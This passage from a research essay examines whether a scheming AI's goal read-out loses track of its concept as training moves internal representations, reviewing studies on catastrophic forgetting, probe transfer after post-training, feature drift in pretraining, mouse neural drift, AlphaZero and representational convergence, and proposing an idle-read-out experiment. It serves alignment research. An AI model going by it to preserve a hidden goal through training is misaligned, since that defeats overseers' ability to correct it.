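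If so, re-carving could change what an agent effectively values even when the goal's read-out and the concept it reads stay the same. A network could keep an accurate concept of harm to birds and a goal that reads it correctly, but start comparing windows by their panes instead of their coatings. Its choices would become worse for birds without either kind of drift. The two-way distinction doesn't cover this case, but the two drifts are still different. Aronowitz can call Masha ambivalent only because Masha's explicit values and dividing lines are distinct enough to conflict.

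### What would restore the old behaviour

A version of the distinction that avoids most of these problems asks what it would take to restore the goal's old response. As before, let g be the goal's signal and c the rest of the network's signal for the same concept, now measured on the same scale. Write 0 for before training and 1 for after. If the two signals agreed at the start, so that g₀ = c₀, then

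g₁ − g₀ = (g₁ − c₁) + (c₁ − c₀).

The first bracket is how far the goal has diverged from the concept. If the read-out's weights haven't changed, this is address drift, and reconnecting the goal to the concept removes it. The second bracket is how much the concept's response to this input has changed. This is referent drift, and reconnecting the goal does not remove it.

Suppose that the coin representation rotates by 30 degrees, as in the earlier example, and the concept also narrows to solid gold. The old goal gave a value of 1 to a plated coin with a shininess of 1, but the refined concept gives that coin 0. The goal's old read-out now returns 0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because referent drift has taken away 1 and address drift has added 0.5. Reconnecting the goal to the refined concept would lower its signal to 0, which is further from the old value. To get back to 1, researchers would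 have to undo the refinement or give the goal a separate term for plated coins.

This calculation doesn't require a theory of meaning, and researchers could apply it separately to each read-out of a messy goal. The loss of plated coins counts as a change in the goal's response, but the calculation doesn't settle whether that change is a correction or a new goal. It also works only if there is a read-out to measure and other parts of the network use the concept and apply it to roughly the same things. For a goal made entirely of habits, or a concept that only the goal uses, there may be no fact about which drift has occurred.

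## Evidence on whether read-outs keep up when representations move

Most available measurements of read-outs losing track of a moving representation concern read-outs other than goals: the output layers of image classifiers, probes on language models, the part of a language model that picks the next word, and decoders that researchers fit to the activity of mouse neurons. They are still informative about goals because a few of these read-outs were corrected while the representation changed and the rest were left uncorrected, as an idle read-out would be.

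### Image classifiers trained on one task after another

A network trained on a series of tasks usually gets much worse at the early ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* introduced the practice of measuring it with refitted read-outs. One experiment split the 100 classes of small photographs in CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each task in turn. After the first task, the network classified 82.2% of that task's test images correctly. After the tenth, it classified 20.8% of them correctly, when guessing would give 10%. A new linear read-out fitted to the final features got 64.8%, recovering 44 of the 61 percentage points lost.

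In this kind of experiment, each task normally has its own output layer, or head, and training on later tasks changes the features but not the weights of earlier heads. Most of the collapse looks like address drift, because a new read-out can still recover the information from the changed features.

Making the network four times as wide raised the refitted head's final accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%, but the old head's accuracy stayed almost the same, at 21.2%. The wider network preserved more information without making it more usable by the old head. The old head improved much more when the researchers mixed 20 stored images per class from earlier tasks into the training data. Its final accuracy was then 61.3%, compared with 76.0% for a refitted head, so the gap between them shrank from 44 points to about 15. Some of this improvement must come from the stored images also keeping the features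 more stable, but the comparison suggests that even occasional correction makes a large difference.

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained a ResNet-18 on the same ten-way split and got a more extreme result. Accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000, and a new linear head on the frozen final features raised it to 0.415. They describe this as recovering 75.7% of the original performance, but elsewhere they give the starting accuracy as 0.630, which would make the recovery 66%.

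An accuracy of exactly zero is hard to explain by feature movement alone. If the features had moved and the head had stayed the same, its answers would be close to random among the ten classes, and about a tenth would be right. We would expect zero if all ten tasks shared one head with 100 possible answers. The first ten classes are never the right answer during the later tasks, so training would lower their scores until the network stopped choosing them. Trivedi and Melwani don't report whether the tasks shared a head, so this explanation is an inference. If it is correct, much of the collapse came from changes in the read-out rather than drift.

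The features had moved a lot too. Trivedi and Melwani compared the main directions of activity before and after the later tasks and found an average angle of 79 degrees between them, where 90 would mean no overlap. The five main directions of the old activity captured 5.4% of the final activity. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 units, so five random directions would capture about 1%. The main 300 directions captured 58.3%, almost exactly what 300 random directions would capture. The original head would probably have done badly on these features even if nothing had overwritten it.

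Overwriting and movement could therefore each have been enough to ruin performance, and the published numbers don't separate them. Saving the head after the first task and putting it back on the final network would. If accuracy returned, overwriting had caused the loss, and if it didn't, the features had moved so far that the saved head no longer worked on them.

How much a read-out loses its target may also depend on which layer it reads. In Trivedi and Melwani's network, refitted probes on the first three blocks of layers did as well after the later tasks as before, or slightly better. Only the last block lost accuracy, from 0.616 to 0.468. A two-task experiment in the 2022 paper shows the same pattern. In the second-to-last block, a similarity score between old and new activity fell to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a refitted probe lost only about one percentage point. Because that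 score ignores rotation, the activity must have changed in more complicated ways than rotating, yet the information survived.

### Loss that a refitted read-out can hide

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that results like these make features look more durable than they are. A probe can often do fairly well on a task before the network has trained on it, because features learned for other images are useful for these ones too. They therefore measure how much of a task's own contribution disappears:

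relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it).

Suppose a refitted probe is 70% accurate before the network trains on a task, 85% just after, and 71% at the end. Accuracy fell by only 14 points, but that is 93% of the 15 points gained from training on the task.

Hess and colleagues trained networks on 19 tasks of five classes each. By this measure, forgetting was about as large in the features as in the heads, except on the first few tasks. To find out why those were different, they trained the same networks again but skipped one task. On the sixth task, refitted probes scored 13 points higher for a network that had just trained on it than for one that had skipped it. By the end of the series, the lead was one point, within the margin of error. The same happened for each of the first nine tasks, with leads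 of 12 to 23 points shrinking to about two or less. By the end, the probes were therefore mostly picking up information that the network could have learned from the other tasks.

The lost features were also useful. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and fitted a probe to all the copies together. Over the series, the probe's accuracy on a task that no copy had been trained on rose by about 37 percentage points, compared with about 25 for the single continually trained network.

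So refitting can succeed even when the network has lost most of what it learned specifically about the old classes. For a goal, such a loss would be neither address drift nor referent drift, because the concept would be largely gone. The risk is greatest for concepts that later training doesn't use, like the old classes in these experiments. Information shared by several tasks did survive, but the old heads still fell to about chance accuracy, even on the first tasks, where the features kept much of their usefulness. These classifiers therefore show read-outs losing access to shared information that the network still has.

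### Language models before and after post-training

These image networks change drastically because each new task entirely replaces the last. Capability training usually starts with a working language model, which keeps using most of what it has already learned. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

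The researchers first located where the models store simple facts. They gave a model a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, and a false one placing Seattle there. They then reran the false statement, replacing the activity at one word and one layer with the activity from the true statement. If the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true", that location carried relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every word and layer produced a map. In the Llama family, the maps for the base model and Meta's Instruct model had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements. These figures mainly show that the strongest locations coincide, because the researchers set all the weaker effects to zero.

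A concept can stay at the same layer and word while its direction there changes, so Du and colleagues also swapped activity between the base and post-trained models. Base-model activity almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. The failures matter more for an idle read-out because, like the base model, it would have to use weights from before the further training to read activity from after it.

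Probes for truthfulness held up better. Subtracting a model's average activity over false statements from its average over true ones gives a direction that separates the two. On six sets of statements, a probe built this way from the base model classified the Instruct model's activity with 81 to 99% accuracy. It was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than a probe built from the Instruct model itself, and on two sets it was more than three points more accurate. The base model's probe kept working without any correction during post-training because the representation had hardly moved relative to it.

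The direction for refusing harmful requests did not transfer from the base model to the Instruct model in the same way. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activity cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. Adding its own direction made the Instruct model refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

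This result is limited evidence of address drift, because post-training may have built a new mechanism for refusing instead of moving an old one. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, and removing its own direction barely changed that, so the direction was never a good way to control refusal. However, adding the base direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests and made another post-trained version of Llama refuse 85%. It had almost no effect in the Instruct model, and that difference fits address drift better. The test is also indirect, since it measures the effect of pushing activity along a direction, not whether an old read-out can still detect the concept.

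*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 23 pairs of base and instruction-trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each model, Raju recorded the activity produced by a set of prompts, measured the distance between every pair of prompts, and compared the ranking of these distances before and after post-training. The average change was 25.1% by this measure and 12.9% by the standard similarity score. In the Llama models, the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%.

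Comparing distances between prompts detects changes in how inputs relate to one another, which could come from concepts being divided up differently, from stretching of the activation space, or from new features. It can't detect the simplest kind of address drift, a rotation of the whole space, because rotation leaves those distances unchanged. The comparison also averages over everything the activity encodes, so post-training could change a Llama model's overall geometry substantially and still leave a particular direction, such as the one for truthfulness, nearly where it was.

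Post-training is also short compared with pretraining. The frozen probes in Duan's study and in Ravulapalli and Chadha's did worse than the one for truthfulness, so whether an uncorrected read-out keeps working seems to vary with the concept and the training.

### Directions that keep moving during pretraining

Representations have much more time to move during pretraining. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed individual features through the pretraining of the language model Pythia-410M. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They fitted one autoencoder to each saved stage of training, starting each from the previous one so that a feature kept the same number throughout.

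Some features respond to a single word from the start, while others gradually come to respond to a group of related words. Xu and colleagues counted a feature as formed once its meaning stopped changing. Many features' directions kept moving after that point and settled only late in training. The model kept improving while these directions moved, so the parts that used the features must have adjusted to the new directions.

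This is the closest evidence in language models for the kind of movement that address drift requires, but it has two weaknesses. Xu and colleagues judged a feature's meaning from the inputs that activated it most strongly, so they could have missed changes in how it responded to borderline cases. A feature for gold coins could stop responding to gold-plated coins while its 25 strongest examples remained solid gold. They also measured how far each direction was from its own final position, so if many directions rotated together, they would all appear to drift even though their relations to one another stayed the same. Such a rotation would affect only a read-out that didn't turn with them.

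Xu and colleagues also give a simple reason why such movement is gradual. If the gradient is never larger than G, and changing the weights by one unit changes a layer's activity by at most L, then one training step with learning rate η changes the activity by at most ηLG. A read-out in use can easily follow such small changes. But this bound doesn't usefully limit how far the activity can move over 100,000 steps, so it doesn't protect a read-out that never adjusts.

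He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied a read-out that is always in use. The last step of a language model multiplies its final activity h by a list of weights w for each word in its vocabulary, and the results determine how likely each word is to come next. The score for a word can change because the activity changes, because the weights change, or because both do:

change in score = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

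He and colleagues separated these causes by decoding saved activity with the output weights from other points in training. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 wrongly assigned "is" a higher probability than "are". Decoding the same activity with the output weights from the end of training made "are" more likely. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's verb predictions were still at chance.

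The output read-out caught up soon afterwards, reorganizing most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. From then on, the weights that best decoded each stage's activity came from that stage or a neighbouring one. This suggests that activity and read-out kept changing together, and that weights frozen at one stage would gradually have become a worse match for the activity.

He and colleagues then pretrained small models that differed in how fast the output read-out learned. The gap between what a probe could find and what the model expressed closed by step 1,024 when the read-out learned at the normal rate or four times that rate, and by step 2,048 when it learned at a quarter of the normal rate. The final losses were nearly the same, so the slow read-out caught up later but did about as well in the end. An idle read-out is like one with a learning rate of zero, so by extension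 it would never catch up. The comparison is imperfect, since the early gap exists partly because the output read-out is still being trained for the first time, whereas a goal's read-out would have started out correct.

### A changing code in the mouse brain

Neuroscientists face a similar puzzle in mice, which can keep performing a learned task equally well for weeks while the neurons involved change what they respond to. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* analyses recordings from an earlier study of mice running through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The recordings come from the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation, where many neurons fire at a particular place in the maze. In the earlier study, 60% of the neurons with a clear preferred place had changed it after two weeks.

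On any one day, a weighted sum of a few hundred neurons' activity could estimate the mouse's position in a maze 4.5 metres long, with an average error of about 47 centimetres. When the researchers applied the same weights on other days, the estimate got worse the further apart the days were. No more than 1% of the neurons ranked in the most informative tenth every day, so a read-out couldn't have avoided the problem by relying on a few stable neurons.

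The researchers fitted the weights from outside, as with a probe, so this result doesn't show that read-outs in the mouse's own brain failed. The mice went on performing well, so something must have kept the information usable. The explanations neuroscientists have proposed are also ways a read-out in an artificial network might stay accurate.

### Ignored directions and redundancy

Some of the movement in the mouse recordings was perpendicular to the read-out's weights, so it did not change the read-out's output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment, the drift had an alignment of 0.36 with the directions in which activity already varied from one run to the next, and only 0.15 with the directions that encode the mouse's position. But movement in directions the read-out ignores explains only part of its stability, because 0.15 was still clearly above chance, and even a single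 set of weights fitted to several days at once did worse than weights fitted separately to each day.

A fixed read-out in the brain could keep working even when a decoder fitted to recorded activity fails, if the fitted weights are a poor guide to the brain's own. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) describes a simulation in which neurons inhibit one another and jointly encode an input that a fixed read-out can recover. If one neuron becomes harder to excite, it inhibits its neighbours less, so they fire more and make up for its lost contribution. Individual neurons start or stop responding, or change their preferred input, as they do in real brains, but the total that reaches the fixed read-out stays about the same. Decoders fitted to the simulated activity on one day still fail on later days. A decoder fitted to many days does almost as well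 as possible, because it can learn which variation to ignore.

A probe can therefore fail even when the read-out still works, and the same could be true of goals. Researchers usually fit a probe at one moment in training, whereas gradient descent may have shaped a goal's read-out over thousands of steps as the representation shifted. Such a read-out might already ignore the directions that moved most while it was in use, and frozen probes would then exaggerate address drift. But the simulated network has a mechanism that keeps the total constant, and there is no particular reason to expect an artificial network to have one that serves an idle goal.

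Redundancy helps when many neurons carry the same signal and change independently. If a read-out averages N neurons, each with an independent error of typical size σ, the average has an error of about σ/√N. With 100 neurons and individual errors of 0.5, the average's error is about 0.05. If each neuron's error grows as a random walk, in proportion to the square root of time, the average of 100 neurons takes 100 times as long as a single neuron to reach a given error.

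Averaging over redundant units only postpones the failure, and it depends on the units' errors being independent. A rotation moves all the units in a coordinated way, so averaging doesn't remove it. Redundancy alone was also not enough in the mouse data, where a fixed decoder got worse faster on simulations of purely random drift with matching statistics than on the real recordings. A goal that reads its concept in several places, as the maze-solving network did with its 11 cheese-tracking channels, might gain some protection from redundancy. But extra capacity doesn't automatically provide that protection, since the wider image classifier's old head did no better.

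### Continual correction, with and without the right answer

Correcting the read-out works even when the representation's movement affects it directly. In the maze study, the researchers updated the decoder's weights after each moment of recording, in proportion to its error multiplied by the neurons' activity. Changing the weights by about 10% a day kept the average error for one mouse at 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. Without these updates, the decoder got steadily worse. Random drift would have needed changes of 93% a day, so the real drift was much easier to follow. With 1,238 neurons pooled from several mice, less than 4% a day was enough.

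A small calculation shows how correction limits the damage. Suppose the correct read-out turns by d degrees a day, and correction removes a fraction k of the mismatch at the end of each day. The mismatch e stops growing when

e = (1 − k)(e + d), which gives e = d(1 − k)/k.

If the correct read-out turns by one degree a day and correction removes a quarter of the mismatch each day, the read-out in use stays about three degrees behind. Without correction, it is 30 degrees off after a month.

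The rule in the maze study is a form of gradient descent, and it works only because the decoder receives the mouse's true position at every moment and can be corrected against it. An idle read-out has no equivalent error signal.

Micou and O'Leary asked whether a read-out could keep up without being given the correct outputs. In their model, each neuron responds most to inputs from a preferred direction, and the decoder is given these directions only on the first day. After that, it infers them from correlations between neurons' activity. Two neurons that often fire together probably have similar preferred directions, so if a neuron stops firing with one group and starts firing with another, its preferred direction has probably changed. Correlations reveal only the angles between preferred directions, not the orientation of the whole set, so the decoder also needs its estimates from the day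 before. Errors can build up from day to day, but the decoder stays accurate long after a fixed one has fallen to chance.

This works better if a few neurons change suddenly than if all of them change slightly, because a large jump is easier to tell from noise. Micou and O'Leary estimated that sudden jumps made up about 74% of the changes in the parietal recordings and 58% in slower-drifting recordings from the visual cortex. Each figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points, and they treat the difference between the two areas as preliminary.

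Gradual movement helps a read-out that learns from its errors, because each correction can be small, but hinders one that has to infer the movement from activity alone. Gradient descent moves representations gradually, so it suits read-outs in use. It would make an idle read-out harder to correct, even if the network had a way to do so. Brains may have one, since several proposed learning rules adjust connections according to which neurons fire together, whether or not a reward is at stake. Ordinary gradient descent has no equivalent. Micou and O'Leary suggest changing gradient descent so that each update concentrates on fewer weights, which would produce sudden changes that later layers could correct more easily.

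### Read-outs in use and read-outs left alone

Xu and colleagues and Raju measured representations, not read-outs. The other results sort as follows.

| Read-out | Did anything correct it as the representation changed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights of Pythia (He and colleagues) | Yes | Lagged early in pretraining, then caught up |
| Mouse-position decoder with updates (*Stable task information from an unstable neural population*) | Yes | Stayed accurate |
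| Simulated decoder using correlations (Micou and O'Leary) | Yes, without the right answers | Stayed accurate for a long time, then got worse |
| First head, with stored images (*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*) | Partly | Fell from 82.4% to 61.3%; a refitted one got 76.0% |
| First head, without stored images (same paper) | No | Fell from 82.2% to 20.8%; a refitted one got 64.8% |
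| Heads for earlier tasks (Hess and colleagues) | No | Fell to about chance; the features also lost most of what each task had added, except on the first few |
| Mouse-position decoder without updates | No | Got steadily worse |
| Base model's truthfulness probe (Du and colleagues) | No | At most 2.3 points worse than a refitted one |
| Base model's refusal direction (same paper) | No | Had little effect in the Instruct model |
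| Read-out of a simulated spiking network (Haimerl and Machens) | No | Stayed accurate |
| First head of a ResNet-18 (Trivedi and Melwani) | Unclear; training may have overwritten it | Fell from 0.548 to 0.000; a new one got 0.415 |

The read-outs that received full correction all stayed accurate or caught up. This supports the earlier assumption that the parts of a network that predict prices or plan purchases would follow a concept as it moved. It also means that a goal whose signal regularly affects reward is unlikely to undergo much address drift on inputs like those in training. Kumar and colleagues' image classifiers suggest that this protection may not extend to other inputs.

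Some uncorrected read-outs kept working and others failed, so a lack of correction makes address drift possible but doesn't guarantee it. The truthfulness probe survived because post-training barely moved the concept, and the simulated spiking network was built so that changes would cancel out. The worst failures came when training dropped the old task. A language model that keeps training on varied text and tasks doesn't abandon its everyday concepts, so the near-total collapse of old classifier heads is probably worse than what would happen to a goal about gold coins. The collapse may be a better guide for a goal about something that later training never mentions.

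### The missing experiment on an idle read-out

None of these studies tests the case that matters most for a schemer's goal, in which training builds a read-out, the read-out stops affecting the loss, and the rest of the network keeps using the concept it reads. The old classifier heads come close, since training built them and then stopped changing them, but the later tasks didn't involve the old classes. The truthfulness probe reads a concept that language models keep using, but researchers fitted it separately from the network's training. It may therefore lack whatever robustness a read-out gains from long training, and the network had never adapted to it.

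A small agent would be enough for a first attempt. Researchers could train it to choose between boxes according to how many gold coins they contain, until it had a clear read-out for the coin concept. They would then continue training it on other tasks that need the concept, such as predicting prices and weights, while preventing the coin-seeking signal from affecting reward. An identical copy of the agent would get the same training but would still be rewarded for choosing the right boxes. Weight decay would have to be off for the idle read-out, because shrinking weights would confound the result.

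At intervals, the researchers would let the idle signal control the agent's choices again and compare it with the price predictor and the rewarded copy. If the idle agent began choosing shiny boxes while the price predictor and the copy still recognized coins, its read-out would have undergone address drift. If both agents and the price predictor stopped treating plated coins as coins, the concept would have changed and every read-out would have followed it. If nothing changed, the working read-outs might have kept the concept stable for the idle one too.

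The experiment could also vary how many other parts of the network use the concept, and slow the goal's learning by degrees instead of switching it off, as He and colleagues did with the output weights. The later training would need to be long and varied. After a short run, an idle read-out might still work only because the representation had hardly moved, as seems to have happened with truthfulness in Llama.

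## Evidence on whether capability training re-carves concepts

Several studies have followed concepts, rather than read-outs, through training. A concept that looks different afterwards may still cover the same inputs. The network may represent it more strongly or in a new direction, or may have added other concepts beside it. To tell whether the coverage has changed, researchers need to test inputs that the old concept and a re-carved one would classify differently, and few studies have done this.

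### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tracked human chess concepts through the training of a network that learned only by playing against itself. They defined each concept as a formula that turns a board position into a number. Some formulas were simple, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). At each layer and each saved stage of training, they fitted a separate linear probe to predict the formula's value from the network's activity.

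Because the probes were refitted at each checkpoint, a concept's direction could rotate without lowering their accuracy. Most probes became more accurate as play improved. Many began improving around step 32,000 of one million, and from step 64,000 a probe halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. These results mostly show concepts forming and getting stronger.

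A few concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers. One was Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the value of the pieces to the position. McGrath and colleagues report that probes on later layers fitted this score less well after 100,000 training steps, and they take this as evidence that AlphaZero values material differently from Stockfish. If so, the network's concept moved away from the human one as its play improved, which would be re-carving. But elsewhere they describe the same plot as showing a decline in later layers at all points in training, which would make the decline unrelated to playing strength. They also suggest another explanation for such drops, which is that early layers may compute a quantity that later layers use and then discard, or encode in a form that a linear probe can't read.

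They also examined how the network's estimate of who is winning depended on these concepts. At each stage they fitted a formula of the form

value ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is a concept's score, each w is its weight, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. Material began to count at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, noticed a matching change in the games. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices of material by the 64,000-step version.

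The concept scores in this formula are fixed, so the changing weights don't show that training re-carved any of them. But "winning position" is itself a concept, and what the network counted as one did change. At first the network judged mainly by who had more material, and later it took more account of threats and king safety. One could also say that the concept always meant "position that leads to a win", since training always compared the estimate with game results, and that the network simply got better at recognizing such positions. On either description, a goal that read this concept perfectly would have come to seek different positions.

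The study's error analysis is its most useful part for detecting re-carving. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the fully trained network's probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong, the worst 0.05% of the test set. In 12 of these the probe gave White a better score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken. The two programs have a reason to differ there, because Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula needn't anticipate the next capture, whereas AlphaZero's network sometimes has to evaluate a position halfway through an exchange. Random errors would be unlikely to fall on a single kind of position like this. Because the analysis covers only one stage of training, it shows a difference between the two programs but not whether AlphaZero's concepts changed during training.

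### Features that appear and fade during pretraining

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder to look for changes within language models. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but fits one dictionary of features to several training checkpoints at once. The dictionary has separate weights for each checkpoint, so a feature can change direction and still count as the same feature. They applied the crosscoder to three models with about a billion parameters each and estimated how much deleting each feature would harm the model's ability to choose the right verb form.

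In Pythia, accuracy on this task rose from about 50% to over 90% by the time the model had read 4 billion tokens. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for the word "woman" and the word fragment "-ists". At 4 billion, there was one for plural nouns that describe people. By 286 billion, there were features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", although accuracy had barely changed since 4 billion. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features worked in only one language. By the end of training, more of the important features were shared between languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as single-language features merging into shared ones.

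This looks like the merging of concepts, but the method can't distinguish it from the addition of new concepts. A crosscoder gives each feature one activation per input, computed from all the stages together:

f = max(0, W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + b),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the network's activity at the three stages. A feature therefore can't respond to plated coins at one stage and ignore them at the next. If the concept "gold coin" narrowed in place, the crosscoder would have to use one feature that fades and another that emerges, just as it would if the network had built a second concept beside the first.

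A feature that becomes less important for one task may also still exist. The "woman" detector had 55% of its total importance for verb agreement at the first stage, 10% at the second and 34% at the third. The model presumably didn't forget the word and then learn it again. The study is good evidence that pretraining keeps adding and reorganizing features long after performance on a task levels off. It doesn't show whether any existing concept came to cover different things. Neither does the work of Xu and colleagues, who judged features by their strongest examples.

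### Models trained on their own output

A dictionary of features can also serve as a read-out, either frozen or refitted. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five generations, each only on text written by the previous one. A parallel series received the same amount of training on real text. The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to each original model, then applied it to later generations, both unchanged and after further fitting.

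The unchanged dictionary got steadily worse at reconstructing the models' activity, relative to the series trained on real text. In Gemma, this effect was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Fitting the dictionary further removed most of the gap, so the activity had moved but a similar kind of dictionary could still describe it. Even after the further fitting, Pythia probes limited to one, two or five features did worse than in the real-text series. Probes that used every feature did about as well, so the information was still there but had spread over more features. Gemma showed no lasting drop in the limited probes' performance.

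This could mean that Pythia had split its concepts, but Gupte and colleagues offer a simpler possibility, which is that two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activity equally well while dividing it along different axes. Suppose one feature carries the whole coin signal, and another carries an unrelated signal that varies just as much. If the refitted dictionary's axes are turned by 45 degrees, each new feature has a correlation of only 0.71 with the coin signal, though the two together still recover it completely. Information can therefore spread over more features even if every concept covers exactly what it did before.

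The experiment is also a poor model of capability training, because the models got worse. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) was 2.13 times as high in Pythia as in its control, and 1.46 times as high in Gemma. Gemma's control series, which improved, is the closest thing to capability training. But the main results are all differences from the control, so they don't show how well the original dictionary still fit a model that was improving.

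### The same concepts in different models

If training easily re-carved concepts, we would expect models of different sizes to end up with different ones. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a good deal of agreement between pairs of models from the same family. They fitted an affine map between each pair, which multiplies one model's activity by a matrix and adds a constant to approximate the other's. With this map, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia worked on the 160-million-parameter version without retraining. Averaged over eight datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. We would expect this result if the two models have the same concepts at different addresses.

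Chen and colleagues found that structural features transferred fairly consistently between two sizes of GPT-2, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. To distinguish the two types, they had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different subject matter. They classified features that were active in every version as structural, such as one that detects the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings.

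"Gold coin" is a semantic concept, so it belongs to the less predictable group. When a semantic feature fails to transfer, the larger model may have split the old concept or kept it in a form that the map doesn't capture. How often a model uses a concept may matter too. Directions that made one Gemma model reply in a given language worked in another Gemma model for only some languages, and tended to work better for more common ones.

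In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of features for four base models from different developers, with separate weights to translate each model's activity into and out of it. They then froze the shared features and trained only new translation weights for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a post-trained version of one of the four. The shared dictionary reconstructed this model's activity slightly better than a dictionary trained for that model alone.

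So post-training seems to have left this model with much the same features, possibly at new addresses. However, the Pythia result is a reason not to infer unchanged features from good reconstruction alone. Ognev and colleagues compared the features more directly. For a typical feature, about 31 of the 50 inputs that activated it most strongly in the Instruct model were also among the top 50 in the other models, the same overlap as among the original four. These inputs are the clearest examples, though, and two models can agree on those but differ on borderline ones. The models also used the shared features somewhat differently. A score for each feature's effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

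### The dispute over convergence

The Platonic representation hypothesis (2024) holds that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this is right, training moves concepts towards a shared form, and a concept already close to that form should change little with further training. But weaker models would also represent concepts differently from stronger ones, so the hypothesis predicts that concepts change while a model improves and become stable only as they approach the shared form.

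A common test uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image, it finds the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to the image's own according to a language model, then counts the matches. About 1% would match by chance. Using images from Wikipedia, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that 14% matched for the best pair of layers in one vision model and one language model. A pair of vision models reached 54%, and a pair of language models about 50%.

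Critics have questioned both the size of the agreement and its trend. Herbst and colleagues report that *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that among newer language models, better models no longer match vision models more closely. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared the scores with those from randomly shuffled data, because larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to agreement. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend in measures of overall geometry mostly disappeared while the trend in shared neighbours remained, so stronger models increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612, so some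 of the resemblance comes from their common design.

The latest replies defend part of the hypothesis. In November 2026, Herbst and colleagues reported that the trend holds for newer models when the captions are good. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people and 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59. Agreement with the vision model did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the critics' correction may itself have removed the trend in overall geometry, because it adjusts the highest score over all pairs of layers, but they consider the question open.

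Theorists disagree as well. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that networks trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if they train on pairs of observations of the same scene. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting one observation's representation from the other's. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) replies that the proof fails in the ideal case, where each observation fully determines the scene. With 60 possible scenes and 8-dimensional representations, the perfect solutions form a family with 436 dimensions, and rotations account for only 28 of them. Two networks could therefore train perfectly and still represent the scenes quite differently.

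Experimental evidence also supports agreement up to a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes each word by the direction in a model's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, even for words not used in the fit. This is consistent with the models sharing concepts but having them at different addresses.

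These results don't establish where the boundaries of concepts lie. Two models could agree on the ten captions most similar to "a gold coin on a table" while only one counts plated coins as gold. The comparisons are also between separate models, whereas a goal depends on what happens inside one model as its training continues. At most, the convergence results suggest that capability training is unlikely to disrupt the broad arrangement of concepts.

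### A factuality direction that changes sides

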